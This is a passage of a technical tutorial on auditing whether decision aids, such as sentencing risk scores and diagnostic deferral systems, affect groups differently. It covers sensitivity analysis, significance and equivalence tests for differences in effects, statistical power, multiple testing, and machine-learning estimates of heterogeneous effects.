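Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations differently for different groups. Among defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than others, women about 12% shorter, and young people about 23% shorter, after adjustment for differences between judges. These gaps were measured while the score was in use. Judges may have treated the groups just as differently before it was introduced, in which case the score did not cause the gaps.

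The leniency towards young people matters because youth raises the risk score. Simulations by Stevenson and Doleac suggest that strict adherence to the score would have lengthened young people's sentences, so judges' discretion protected them. That discretion also cancelled most of the reduction in punishment that the score might have brought. In three of four simulations in the appendix, following the recommendations would have cut incarceration by 7 to 19 points. In the fourth, which gave every high-risk person an average sentence, incarceration rose by 5 points.

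Even perfect adherence might have done little for public safety, because the score predicted reoffending poorly. Given a random pair of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, the score ranked them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A more complex model that used more information, including race, reached only 59%.

Another study of Virginia reached a more favourable conclusion about incarceration. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), researchers who examined over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions found markedly less jail time for low-risk offenders, along with apparent discrimination against Black offenders. The two studies may be compatible, because if judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, low-risk offenders would benefit while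 total incarceration hardly changed. A racial gap among people who all have scores does not show what the gap would have been without the scores.

### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Some courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so defendants get a strict or lenient judge by chance. Economists use the judge as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in something that was not randomized.

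Suppose judge 1 opens a score in 90% of cases and judge 2 in 10%, and judge 1 makes 4 fewer mistakes per hundred cases. Dividing the difference in mistakes by the difference in use gives the estimated effect of opening the score:

−4 / (0.90 − 0.10) = −5 points.

This assumes that the judges make different numbers of mistakes only because they use the score differently, which is implausible for any two judges. The assumption can also fail for just one group. If judge 1 has always been unfairly harsh on group B, the calculation will count mistakes that judge 1 would have made anyway as effects of the score.

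Random assignment of cases to judges is more useful against selective labels, because evaluators can observe whether people released by lenient judges offend, including those whom stricter judges would have detained. Suppose one judge releases 60% of group B, and 12% of those released offend. Another releases 80%, and 16% of those released offend. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate that 20% of group B would offend if released. Evaluators can then estimate each judge's mistakes. The judge who releases 80% releases people who then offend in 0.80 × 16% = 12.8% of all cases. Another 20% − 12.8% = 7.2% would offend but are detained. This judge detains 20% in total, so the remaining 20% − 7.2% = 12.8% are detained needlessly. The Dane County trial could measure only changes in such mistakes, not their level.

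The line may be less reliable for one group. If the most lenient judge releases 95% of group A but 70% of group B, the evaluator has to extend the line by 5 points for A and 30 points for B to reach 100%. The calculation assumes that the line stays straight, and any curve matters more for B because the extension is longer.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) developed tools of this kind to study bail judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These results compare overriding a recommendation with following it, so they do not show whether judges with recommendations do better than judges without any.

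### How strong would an unrecorded cause have to be?

Since nobody can test unconfoundedness directly, analysts ask how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis.

Imagine that the estimated effect of an aid on accuracy is +10 points for group A and +2 for group B. Now suppose a symptom that nobody records makes a correct diagnosis 20 points less likely. In group B, 60% of the patients whose doctors opened the aid have the symptom, compared with 20% of the others. The bias in group B's estimate is the symptom's effect multiplied by the difference in how common it is:

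−20 × (0.60 − 0.20) = −8 points.

The aid's real effect on group B would then be +10. If the symptom were unrelated to use of the aid in group A, the difference in effects would disappear.

If the same imbalance existed in both groups, however, both estimates would be 8 points too low and the difference would remain 8 points. What matters is the difference between the two biases:

estimated difference = true difference + bias(A) − bias(B).

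An unmeasured confounder that biases the estimated effect equally in both groups does not change the difference between those effects, even if the bias is large. But a weaker confounder that acts in only one group can create a difference where none exists. A sensitivity analysis that assumes equal bias in both groups can therefore make a difference in effects look far more secure than it is.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, apply to deferral systems, expresses the strength of unrecorded causes as a single number, Γ. Let e be the chance of treatment given the recorded characteristics, and e* the chance given everything that matters. The model assumes that

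1/Γ ≤ [e* / (1 − e*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, the records contain everything relevant. In the example, if doctors open the aid for half of group B's patients overall, they open it for 75% of those with the symptom. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, so Γ is 3. An analyst can raise Γ gradually, calculate the range of possible effects each time, and report the smallest Γ at which the range for the difference includes zero.

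Gao and Yin give an example of how this can change a decision. A treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart using information that is not in the records, and they treat 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. On a scale where lower numbers are better, the doctors' patients average −1.2 overall, and those who were treated average −1.6. An analyst who assumes the records contain everything that guided the doctors' choices would therefore let an algorithm treat everyone. But treating everyone would give an average of −1.0, which is worse than the doctors' result. An analyst who allows for Γ = 4 would see that treating everyone could be worse and would leave the decision to the doctors.

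Gao and Yin also let Γ vary between decision-makers, because some experts have more information that is not in the records. Γ may vary between groups of patients for the same reason. Doctors may learn more from patients who speak their language, or rely more on impressions when a patient's medical history is short. To choose plausible values, an analyst can leave out a recorded characteristic, such as earlier diagnoses, and see how much the odds of treatment change in each group. If the odds change by a factor of 1.5 in group A and 3 in group B, using the same Γ for both would be hard to justify.

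### How these designs compare with a trial

A randomized trial makes cases with and without the aid comparable within each group, even on characteristics nobody recorded. The Kentucky estimate for Black defendants instead depends on the assumption that, without the law, judges' decisions about those with low scores would have changed by the same amount as their decisions about those with high scores.

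Court records can still answer some questions better than the trial in Dane County did. The trial's interim data come from one judge, so they could not have shown that a racial difference arises because some judges follow a recommendation more than others do. The Kentucky data cover 433 judges. They also show what happened when a whole state adopted the recommendation, which avoids the problem that a judge may react differently to a score that comes with only half of all cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar trade-off in research comparing judges with algorithms: observational studies are more realistic than experiments, but they make it harder to establish what would otherwise have happened.

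A large number of records does not always make an estimate precise. The Kentucky study had about 95 times as many cases as the Dane County comparison of white and non-white men, yet its standard error for the racial difference was 3.5 points, only a little smaller than the 4.6 points in Dane County. Decisions by the same judge tend to resemble each other, so a thousand more cases from one judge add much less information than a thousand from different judges. The small number of Black defendants in the control group before the law probably also limited precision.

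## When is a difference between two groups' effects more than chance?

Any trial or set of records covers a limited number of cases, so the estimated effects for two groups will differ somewhat even if the true effects are equal. If the effect is statistically significant for men but not for women, it doesn't follow that the aid works only for men. Evaluators often draw this conclusion when they try to rule out chance by testing each group separately.

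### Two verdicts are not a comparison

*The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains the mistake with two experiments. Their estimated effects are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The effect of 25 is significant (p = 0.012) and the effect of 10 is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

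Even p-values that look far apart can be compatible with equal effects. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which many would call very strong evidence. If both results came from identical experiments, the difference between them would again be only about 1.1 standard errors.

An effect can also fail to reach statistical significance in one group just because that group is smaller. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, describe an imaginary trial of a blood-pressure drug with 500 older and 260 younger patients. The drug cuts deaths by 27% in the older patients and by 29% in the younger ones, but only the result for the older patients is significant. A test of the difference between the two effects gives p = 0.89.

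### The test of a difference in effects

The correct test uses the difference itself. With τ̂ for an estimated group effect and SE for its standard error,

z = [τ̂(A) − τ̂(B)] / √[SE(A)² + SE(B)²].

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

Analysts often get the same result from a regression. Let Z be 1 for cases with the aid and G be 1 for members of group B, and fit

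Y = α + βZ + γG + δZG + error.

If the effect on group A is β and the effect on group B is β + δ, the test is whether δ differs from zero. Statisticians call δ the interaction, even when it only measures effect modification.

For a randomized trial, EGAP describes an alternative based on repeating the random allocation. The analyst assumes that the aid has the same effect on every case, equal to the estimated average, and uses this to fill in the outcome each case would have had under the other condition. A computer then repeats the allocation thousands of times, each time calculating the difference between the two groups' estimated effects. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which this difference is at least as large as the one observed in the trial.

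The formula for z assumes that chance errors in the two estimates are unrelated. This is reasonable when the groups contain different people whose cases do not affect each other, but less so when the same judges decide both groups' cases. In Albright's Kentucky study, the standard errors were 2.1 points for white defendants and 3.7 for Black defendants. The formula would give 4.3 for the difference, but the published figure is 3.5. Some errors, such as those from a judge who became more lenient for unrelated reasons, probably affected both estimates and partly cancelled out in the difference. A regression can allow for this if the analyst specifies which cases share a judge.

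### The chest X-rays again

Palomba and colleagues concluded that deferring X-rays to an expert benefited only men, but they did not test the difference between the sexes. The p-values they published for each sex allow a rough version of that test. For men, the estimated effect is 26.2 points, and p = 0.00000006 puts it 5.4 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 26.2 / 5.4 = 4.8 points. The same calculation for women gives a standard error of about 5.2 points.

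| | Effect per deferred scan | p-value | Standard error (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +26.2 points | 0.00000006 | 4.8 |
| Women | +14.5 points | 0.005 | 5.2 |
| Men minus women | +11.7 points | about 0.10 (reconstructed) | 7.1 |

The difference is about 1.7 standard errors from zero. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −2 to +26 points. Men may have gained far more than women, or both may have gained equally.

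The strict significance threshold also makes the women's result look weaker than it is. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 main tests across five datasets, seven deferral methods and many levels of coverage. To limit false alarms, they divided 0.05 by 665 and counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0000752. The women's p-value of 0.005 would easily pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the estimate for women would have had to be at least 20 points to pass the stricter one.

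A strict significance threshold is a sensible protection against claiming a benefit that does not exist, but it also makes real benefits easier to miss. The stricter the threshold, the more often an evaluator who reads "not significant" as "no benefit" will be wrong.

The results for One Vs All, another deferral method in the same study, show how misleading the separate tests can be. At the same coverage, the estimated effect was slightly larger for women (18.8 points) than for men (17.5 points). Only the men's effect passed the strict threshold, so by the same reasoning we would conclude that this system, too, benefits only men.

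### Why differences need so much data

A study that is large enough to measure an aid's average effect is usually too small to compare groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), another post on the Columbia blog, explains why. Suppose a trial has N cases, half of them with the aid, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect compares two sets of N/2 cases, so its standard error is

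√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

The difference in effects between two equally large groups involves four sets of N/4 cases, so its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, for example because the aid gains 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many cases.

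The standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is larger when one group is small. If group B makes up a share q of the cases, this standard error is 1/√[q(1 − q)] times that of the average effect.

| Group B's share of cases | Standard error of the difference, relative to the average effect | Sample needed for a difference half as large as the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 16 times |
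| 30% | 2.2 times | 19 times |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 44 times |
| 1% | 10.1 times | 404 times |

Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the average effect if it is as large as they expect. If the trial has two equal groups, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' effects that is half as large as that average effect. If one group makes up only 10% of participants, the chance is about 7%, barely more than the 5% rate of false alarms when there is no difference.

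Most of the differences that such a trial detects are exaggerated, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. In the example with equal groups, the significant estimates average more than three times the true difference. An auditor who finds a large but barely significant difference in a small study should therefore expect a larger study to find a smaller difference.

The factor of 16 applies when the difference is half as large as the average effect. If the effects are 10 and 30 points, the difference equals the average and the factor is 4. If they are 0 and 40, the difference is twice the average and the factor is 1. An aid that helps one group and harms another produces a large difference compared with its average effect, so the difference is easier to detect. In the clinic example at the start, with effects of +10 and −2 points and a fifth of patients in group B,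 detecting the difference would take only about 2.5 times as many patients as detecting the average gain.

Real datasets are often too small even for simpler comparisons. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, includes a simulation of how often an audit would detect a true 5-percentage-point gap in error rates between two groups. The chance was 15% with 1,000 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. In the benchmark data, none of the 78 subgroups had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Measuring a difference in effects as precisely as a gap in error rates takes about four times as many patients in each group, because each group has to be split into patients with and without the aid.

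### Many tests and intersecting groups

An auditor who tests enough groups will find differences by chance. If an aid has exactly the same effect on everyone, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 40% for ten tests.

An aid could fail an intersecting group, such as older Black women, even if it works equally well for men and women, for each race and for each age band. But the number of tests rises quickly when auditors examine these groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 intersecting groups, and 40 independent tests would give an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

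The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Palomba and colleagues used. For 40 tests, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00125. Suppose a trial has 10,000 cases spread evenly over the 40 groups, and doctors err in about 30% of them. Each group has 250 cases, half with the aid, so the standard error of the aid's effect in each group is nearly 6 percentage points. The effect on one group would have to differ from the effect on everyone else by about 19 points to pass the corrected threshold. The correction prevents most false alarms, but it would also hide the harm if the aid made doctors err in 10 more of every 100 cases in one group.

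Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for audits that compare how often an algorithm decides against members of different groups. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm rejects half of all applicants. The strongest possible evidence of a disparity against a group of four would be that all four were rejected, but the probability of that happening by chance is 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

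### Comparisons planned in advance

Corrections work only if the auditor counts every test, including unreported ones. If a developer tries 20 ways of dividing patients and publishes the one with p = 0.03, readers will mistake a likely chance result for a finding. Developers whose aid shows no average benefit have a particular reason to look for a group it helped. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* describes interactions as the "escape valve" in several weak studies whose main effect did not appear.

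EGAP therefore recommends registering a plan before seeing the outcomes. The plan lists the few comparisons that matter most and labels any others as exploratory. This suits fairness audits because discrimination law already names many of the groups to compare, and correcting for three planned tests reduces power much less than correcting for 40. Because tests of differences have so little power, some researchers use a significance threshold of 10% instead of 5%. Godolphin and colleagues say researchers should agree on this threshold in advance.

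Exploratory comparisons are still worthwhile because nobody can predict every way an aid might fail, but any differences they suggest need to be tested on new data. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends following up a consistent result with a study whose sample size is chosen to test it.

According to *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives*, researchers should generally test the effect within each group only after finding a significant difference between the groups' effects. This rule keeps them from inferring a difference just because the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. But it doesn't suit an auditor who wants to know whether an aid harms group B. If the aid harms both groups equally, there is no difference to find, and the harm to group B may go untested.

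### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling is the method that hierarchical models use to stabilise the estimates for small groups. The analyst assumes that the true effects on different groups vary around a common average, and moves each group's estimate towards that average, by more if the estimate is noisy. If *v* is the variance of the true effects between groups and *s* is the standard error of one group's estimate, the weight on the group's own estimate is

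v / (v + s²).

Suppose an aid improves accuracy by 6 points on average, and the true effects on different groups have a standard deviation of 4 points, so v = 16. Two groups each have an estimated effect of −6 points.

| | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Pooled estimate | Chance that the aid harms the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 8 points | 0.2 | +3.6 points | 16% |
| Large group | 2 points | 0.8 | −3.6 points | 98% |

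The last column is based on the assumption that true effects and errors follow a normal distribution. The aid almost certainly harms the large group. For the small group, the apparent harm is probably noise, but a 16% chance of harm may still be reason to collect more data. Reporting the 16% figure is more informative than reporting that the result was not significant.

Pooling also reduces false alarms, because it moves extreme results in tiny groups furthest towards the average. But it can hide a small group that really is an exception. An analyst who knows a reason why the aid may work differently for that group can reduce this risk by including that reason in the model. For instance, if most of a group's scans come from old machines, the model can pull the group's estimate towards those of other groups with old machines instead of towards the overall average.

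### The answer can depend on the scale

As the example of missed diagnoses showed, effects can be equal as ratios but unequal in percentage points, so the result of a significance test can depend on which scale is used. Suppose a trial finds that an aid reduces errors from 40% to 30% in group A and from 20% to 15% in group B, with each of the four rates based on 2,000 cases. A test on percentage points would give p = 0.009, while a test on ratios would give p = 1. The p-values differ because the first test's null hypothesis is that the aid reduces both groups' error rates by the same number of percentage points, and the second's is that it reduces them by the same proportion.

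*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) describes a case from a British trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. The scans were meant to spare babies unnecessary treatment, mostly splints.

| Doctors' suspicion before the trial | Treated without ultrasound | Treated with ultrasound | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 97% | 68% | 0.71 | −28 points |
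| Moderate | 32% | 28% | 0.86 | −4 points |
| Test of equal effects | | | p = 0.14 | p < 0.001 |

An evaluator could report either a very strong difference between the groups or no statistically significant difference. The choice matters most when the groups start from very different rates, as they often do in fairness audits.

White and Elbourne recommend choosing, before seeing the data, the scale on which the effects are most likely to be equal. They want to check whether a trial's overall result applies to every kind of patient. An auditor who wants to know how many people in each group benefit should instead test whether the effects differ in percentage points, even if equal ratios seem more plausible. The auditor should also choose the scale in advance, since otherwise a developer could pick the one on which an aid's effects look equal. But no change of scale can make the effects equal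 if an aid reduces errors in one group and increases them in another.

### What a null result allows an auditor to conclude

Researchers disagree about what to assume when a test finds no significant difference between groups. In medicine, the usual advice is to apply the overall result to everyone. Godolphin and colleagues say that researchers who find no evidence of a difference should not interpret each group's effect in isolation. White and Elbourne defend this default by arguing that investigators start out believing that all patients in a trial respond in broadly similar ways.

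*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have enough power to detect differences in effect between groups, so tests for them may give "a false sense of consistency". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on auditing intersecting groups, recommends treating a group as unresolved if it is too small for a conclusive test. In the paper's simulations, a planted gap of 15 points was statistically significant in about 9% of runs at the smallest group size and 95% at the largest. If auditors suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as which features the procedure uses and how staff apply it.

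In an audit, "unresolved" is the more accurate description of a difference that isn't statistically significant. An auditor can be more precise by reporting the confidence interval and the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting. This is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 20 points in the X-ray study. If deferral had helped men 10 points more than women, the study would probably have missed it.

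To conclude that an aid works about equally well for two groups, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The auditor can reject it, at the 5% level, if both

(D + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − D) / SE > 1.645,

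where D is the estimated difference and SE its standard error. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

In the interim data from Dane County, the score's effect on signature bonds differed by 1.2 points between white and non-white men, with a standard error of 4.6 and a 90% interval from about −6 to +9 points. An auditor who had chosen a margin of 10 points could conclude that the effects were equivalent, but not one who had chosen 5. A sample of that size could not have shown equivalence within 5 points, because even an estimated difference of zero would have had an interval of about −8 to +8. The trial would have needed about seven times as many men to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points if the true difference were zero.

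The interval in the X-ray study runs from about 0 to 23 points, so it supports neither a difference between the sexes at the usual 5% level nor equivalence within any reasonable margin.

The auditor sets the margin by judging how much inequality is tolerable, which can't be determined by statistics alone. Five extra wrong decisions per hundred may be acceptable for a tool that sorts appointment requests but not for one that helps decide whom to jail. The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any null result would pass if the margin were wide enough.

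## Can machine learning find the groups an aid fails?

A planned comparison can only find a failure in a group that somebody thought to name. If an aid fails patients over 70 whose scans come from one old machine, an auditor who compares results by sex and then by race may miss it. Machine learning can search dozens of characteristics at once for the combinations where an aid does worst.

Searching more groups for differences produces more false alarms. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, accept that trial protocols name their subgroups in advance for this reason, but object that such rules make strong, unexpected differences hard to discover. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found that 76 of 189 trials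 in leading economics journals reported effects for subgroups. They argue that looking only at pre-registered groups throws away much valuable information. Researchers usually compromise by searching for differences in one part of the data and checking them in another.

### What a CATE model predicts

A CATE model predicts the aid's effect from the recorded characteristics of a case. For a 45-year-old woman with a scan from a new machine, it might predict a 12-point gain in accuracy. This is an estimate of the average effect on patients like her, and the effect on her could be quite different.

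Analysts usually test a prediction model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Wager and Athey point out that predicted effects can't be tested this way, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the treatment. A CATE model can therefore be badly wrong without analysts being able to tell from any single case.

### Subtracting two outcome models

The simplest method, often called the T-learner, trains one model on the cases with the aid and another on the cases without it. The predicted effect is the difference between their predictions:

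τ̂(x) = m̂₁(x) − m̂₀(x).

The models for treated and untreated cases may each predict outcomes well even when the difference between their predictions is mostly error. In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulates a treatment that has no effect on anyone. On one side of the data 10% of cases receive it, and on the other 90% do. Outcomes follow a jagged curve. Where treated cases are rare, the model trained on them smooths the curve too much, while the model trained on the many untreated cases follows it more closely. Subtracting one model's predictions from the other's produces effects that don't exist.

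If doctors seldom opened an aid for group B, the model of aided cases would be inaccurate for that group, and an auditor could easily report an uneven effect that only reflects how often doctors opened the aid.

### The doubly robust learner

The doubly robust learner starts from the score φ that the section on observational data introduced, which combines the outcome models with a correction for their errors. An analyst proceeds as follows:

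1. Split the cases at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to fit the outcome models m₁ and m₀ and, unless the chance of getting the aid is known, the propensity model e.
3. Calculate φ for every case in the second part.
4. Train a model to predict φ from the characteristics of interest. Its predictions are the estimated CATEs.
5. Swap the two parts, repeat the steps and average the results.

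Kennedy's version splits the cases into three parts, so that the propensity model and the outcome models are also fitted on separate cases. Step 4 can use fewer characteristics than the adjustment for confounding, as *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) explains.

Suppose a hospital runs a trial in which half of all scans come with an aid. The second part of the data has 200 scans, 100 from each group. The outcome models from the first part are crude and predict 80% correct readings with the aid and 70% without it for every scan, whatever the machine. With e = 0.5, a correct reading with the aid gets the score

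φ = 0.8 − 0.7 + (1 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.5,

and the other scores follow in the same way.

| Reading | Score φ | A, new scanner | A, old scanner | B, new scanner | B, old scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With aid, correct | 0.5 | 36 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| With aid, wrong | −1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Without aid, correct | −0.5 | 28 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Without aid, wrong | 1.5 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Average score | | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

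No individual score is a believable effect, since an aid cannot raise the chance of a correct reading by 150 points, but averages of the scores are informative. If the auditor predicts φ from group alone, the estimates are +14 points for A and −4 for B. Adding the scanner gives estimates of +20 points on new scanners and −10 on old ones, with no difference between the groups. The crude outcome models alone would have predicted +10 points for everyone. The correction fixed their error because the trial set the chance of getting the aid at exactly one half.

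Without a trial, the analyst must estimate that chance with a propensity model. Kennedy proves that the resulting bias depends on the product of that model's error and the outcome models' error, so two errors of about 10% leave a bias of about 1%. Across 500 simulations of the treatment with no effect, the squared bias of the doubly robust estimates was about 100 times smaller than that of subtraction.

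As with simple group effects, dividing by e makes the estimates unstable when the aid was rare. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that this problem remains even if the analyst knows the true propensities and outcome models. For effects that follow a simple pattern, the book recommends a method that avoids the division.

### Causal forests

A causal forest looks for the groups directly. It consists of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the cases. To grow a tree, the algorithm splits the cases by one characteristic, such as age above or below 60, and chooses the split that makes the effects in the two halves differ most. It then splits each half again, until it reaches small sets called leaves. The estimated effect in a leaf is

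τ̂(leaf) = (mean outcome with the aid) − (mean outcome without it),

using only the cases in that leaf. For a new case, the forest averages the estimates from the leaves where the case lands, one from each tree.

The split that looks best often does so by luck. Suppose an aid has the same effect on everyone, and an algorithm compares 50 possible splits whose estimated differences each have a standard error of 6 points. If the comparisons are independent, the largest estimated difference will be about 15 points on average. Wager and Athey prevent this from inflating the estimates by requiring "honesty": a tree may use each case's outcome either to choose the splits or to estimate the effects in the resulting groups, but not both. A split chosen by luck then tends to show no difference when the effects are estimated from the other cases.

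Honest estimation uses separate cases to form the groups and to estimate their effects, which leaves fewer cases for each task. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) warns that this approach requires large samples and cites simulations, designed to resemble a randomized trial, in which forests did better without it.

Wager and Athey also proved that an honest forest can produce valid confidence intervals for its predictions if unconfoundedness and overlap hold. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that the proof covers only a small number of characteristics, while people use these methods because they have many characteristics to consider.

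### Checking a pattern on cases the model has not seen

Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore test whether the predictions sort cases well, rather than whether each prediction is right. An auditor trains any CATE model on half of the data, freezes it, and uses it to predict an effect for each case in the other half. The auditor then sorts these held-out cases into bands by predicted effect and measures the actual effect within each band. In a trial, the auditor can do this by comparing cases with and without the aid. Finally, the auditor compares who is in each band.

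Here is an invented example with 4,000 held-out patients.

| Band | Mean predicted effect | Measured effect | Share from group B | Share with old scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −14 points | −8 points | 62% | 85% |
| Second quarter | 0 | +2 | 35% | 40% |
| Third quarter | +9 | +7 | 20% | 15% |
| Highest quarter | +21 | +13 | 13% | 5% |

The measured effects differ by 21 points between the lowest and highest bands, with a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The model's predictions reflect real variation but overstate it, since measured effects rise by only about 0.6 points for each extra point of predicted effect. This slope would be 1 if the predictions were perfect and 0 if they were noise.

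The check is most valuable when effects do not differ between groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a treatment did nothing. A random forest still predicted clearly different effects for different bands, while the held-out estimates were much closer to zero. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the measured effects need not rise from one band to the next, because a poor model may put cases in the wrong order.

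The result also depends on which cases fall in which half, and an analyst could keep splitting the data until a pattern appears. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend making many random splits and reporting the median result. To allow for the extra uncertainty from splitting, they double the median p-value and treat the medians of the upper and lower 95% confidence limits as a 90% interval.

In observational data, a simple comparison within each band would mix the aid's effect with the reasons doctors opened it. *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) warns that predictions from two separate outcome models are also biased in such data. Averaging doubly robust scores within each band is safer if unconfoundedness holds.

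The make-up of the bands can suggest which protected groups an aid may fail, but it doesn't measure the aid's effect on those groups. In the example, Group B makes up 62% of the lowest band, yet the harm in that band could fall entirely on the other 38%. Bands can also hide harm to a small group. If an aid badly harms 1% of patients, those patients make up at most 4% of the lowest quarter and barely change its average effect.

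### Why averaging the predictions can mislead

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average of a model's predicted effects for patients in a group does not generally equal the true group effect, even if the model is correctly specified and trained on data from a randomized trial. An auditor who averages the predictions within group B and reports the result as B's group effect may therefore be wrong.

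This is surprising because the true CATEs of a group's members, measured in percentage points, do average to the group effect. Estimated CATEs may not, because training minimises error across all cases together. Overestimates and underestimates therefore tend to cancel across the whole population, but not necessarily within a group. Most methods also pull predictions towards the overall average to avoid fitting noise, and small groups have little influence on that average.

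The hospital trial shows how serious this can be. Its estimates were +20 points for new scanners and −10 for old ones, with an overall average of +5. Suppose the final model pulls both estimates halfway to the average, to +12.5 and −2.5. The overall average is still +5, but because 80% of group B's scans come from old scanners, B's predictions now average

0.2 × 12.5 + 0.8 × (−2.5) = +0.5 points.

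The direct estimate was −4. A harmful aid now looks slightly helpful for group B, although the model still estimates the average correctly and identifies the worse scanner.

Averaging ratios of error rates can also misstate an aid's effect on a group, even when every prediction is perfect. If an aid cuts errors from 40% to 20% for half of a group and leaves them at 10% for the other half, the two ratios are 0.5 and 1, and their average is 0.75. But errors in the whole group fall from 25% to 15%, a ratio of 0.6. Weighting each ratio by its starting error rate gives the correct result. An unweighted average can also be too low, although Persson and colleagues state that it cannot. If errors stay at 40% in one half and fall from 10% to 5% in the other, the average ratio is again 0.75, but the ratio for the whole group is 0.9.

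### Testing for the bias and correcting it

Persson and colleagues test for group bias by comparing the average prediction for a group with a direct estimate from trial data:

B̂ = (average predicted effect) − (directly estimated effect).

They then check whether B̂ is statistically significant. To correct the bias, an analyst subtracts γB̂ from every prediction for that group. Subtracting all of B̂ would overcorrect groups whose direct estimate is noisy, so the best γ in terms of squared error is

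γ = b² / (b² + σ²),

where b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. Since b is unknown, analysts have to estimate γ from the data.

Suppose the predictions for a group average +3 points and the direct estimate is −2, so B̂ is 5. If σ is 2, substituting B̂ for b gives γ = 25/29 = 0.86, and the corrected average is −1.3 points. If σ is 8, γ is 0.28 and the corrected average is +1.6 points.

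The researchers tried this on a Booking.com experiment that offered a free benefit to encourage hotel bookings in half of 37 million user sessions. They grouped users by country of origin. An existing model predicted a much narrower range of country effects than the experiment measured. For the five largest countries, the model's bias was within one standard deviation of the measured country effects. For the smallest, it ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations. Some of that spread must be noise in the direct estimates for small countries, so the spread overstates how wrong the model was.

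All the corrections reduced the worst overestimate from more than four standard deviations to just over one. Subtracting the full B̂ also increased the worst underestimate by nearly one standard deviation, but the more cautious corrections avoided this. In simulations with about 10,000 cases per group, every correction removed most of the bias when the estimates were biased. When they were unbiased, subtracting the full B̂ added error, while correcting only statistically significant biases changed almost nothing.

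An auditor who already knows which groups to compare has little use for the correction, because it requires a direct estimate of each group's effect, which is what the auditor wanted. Persson and colleagues note that methods which estimate the group effect directly do not have this bias. The correction is for organisations that want to keep using a model's individual predictions. It also shifts the predictions for everyone in a group by the same amount, so it cannot show which members of group B an aid harms.

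### Should the model see race or sex?

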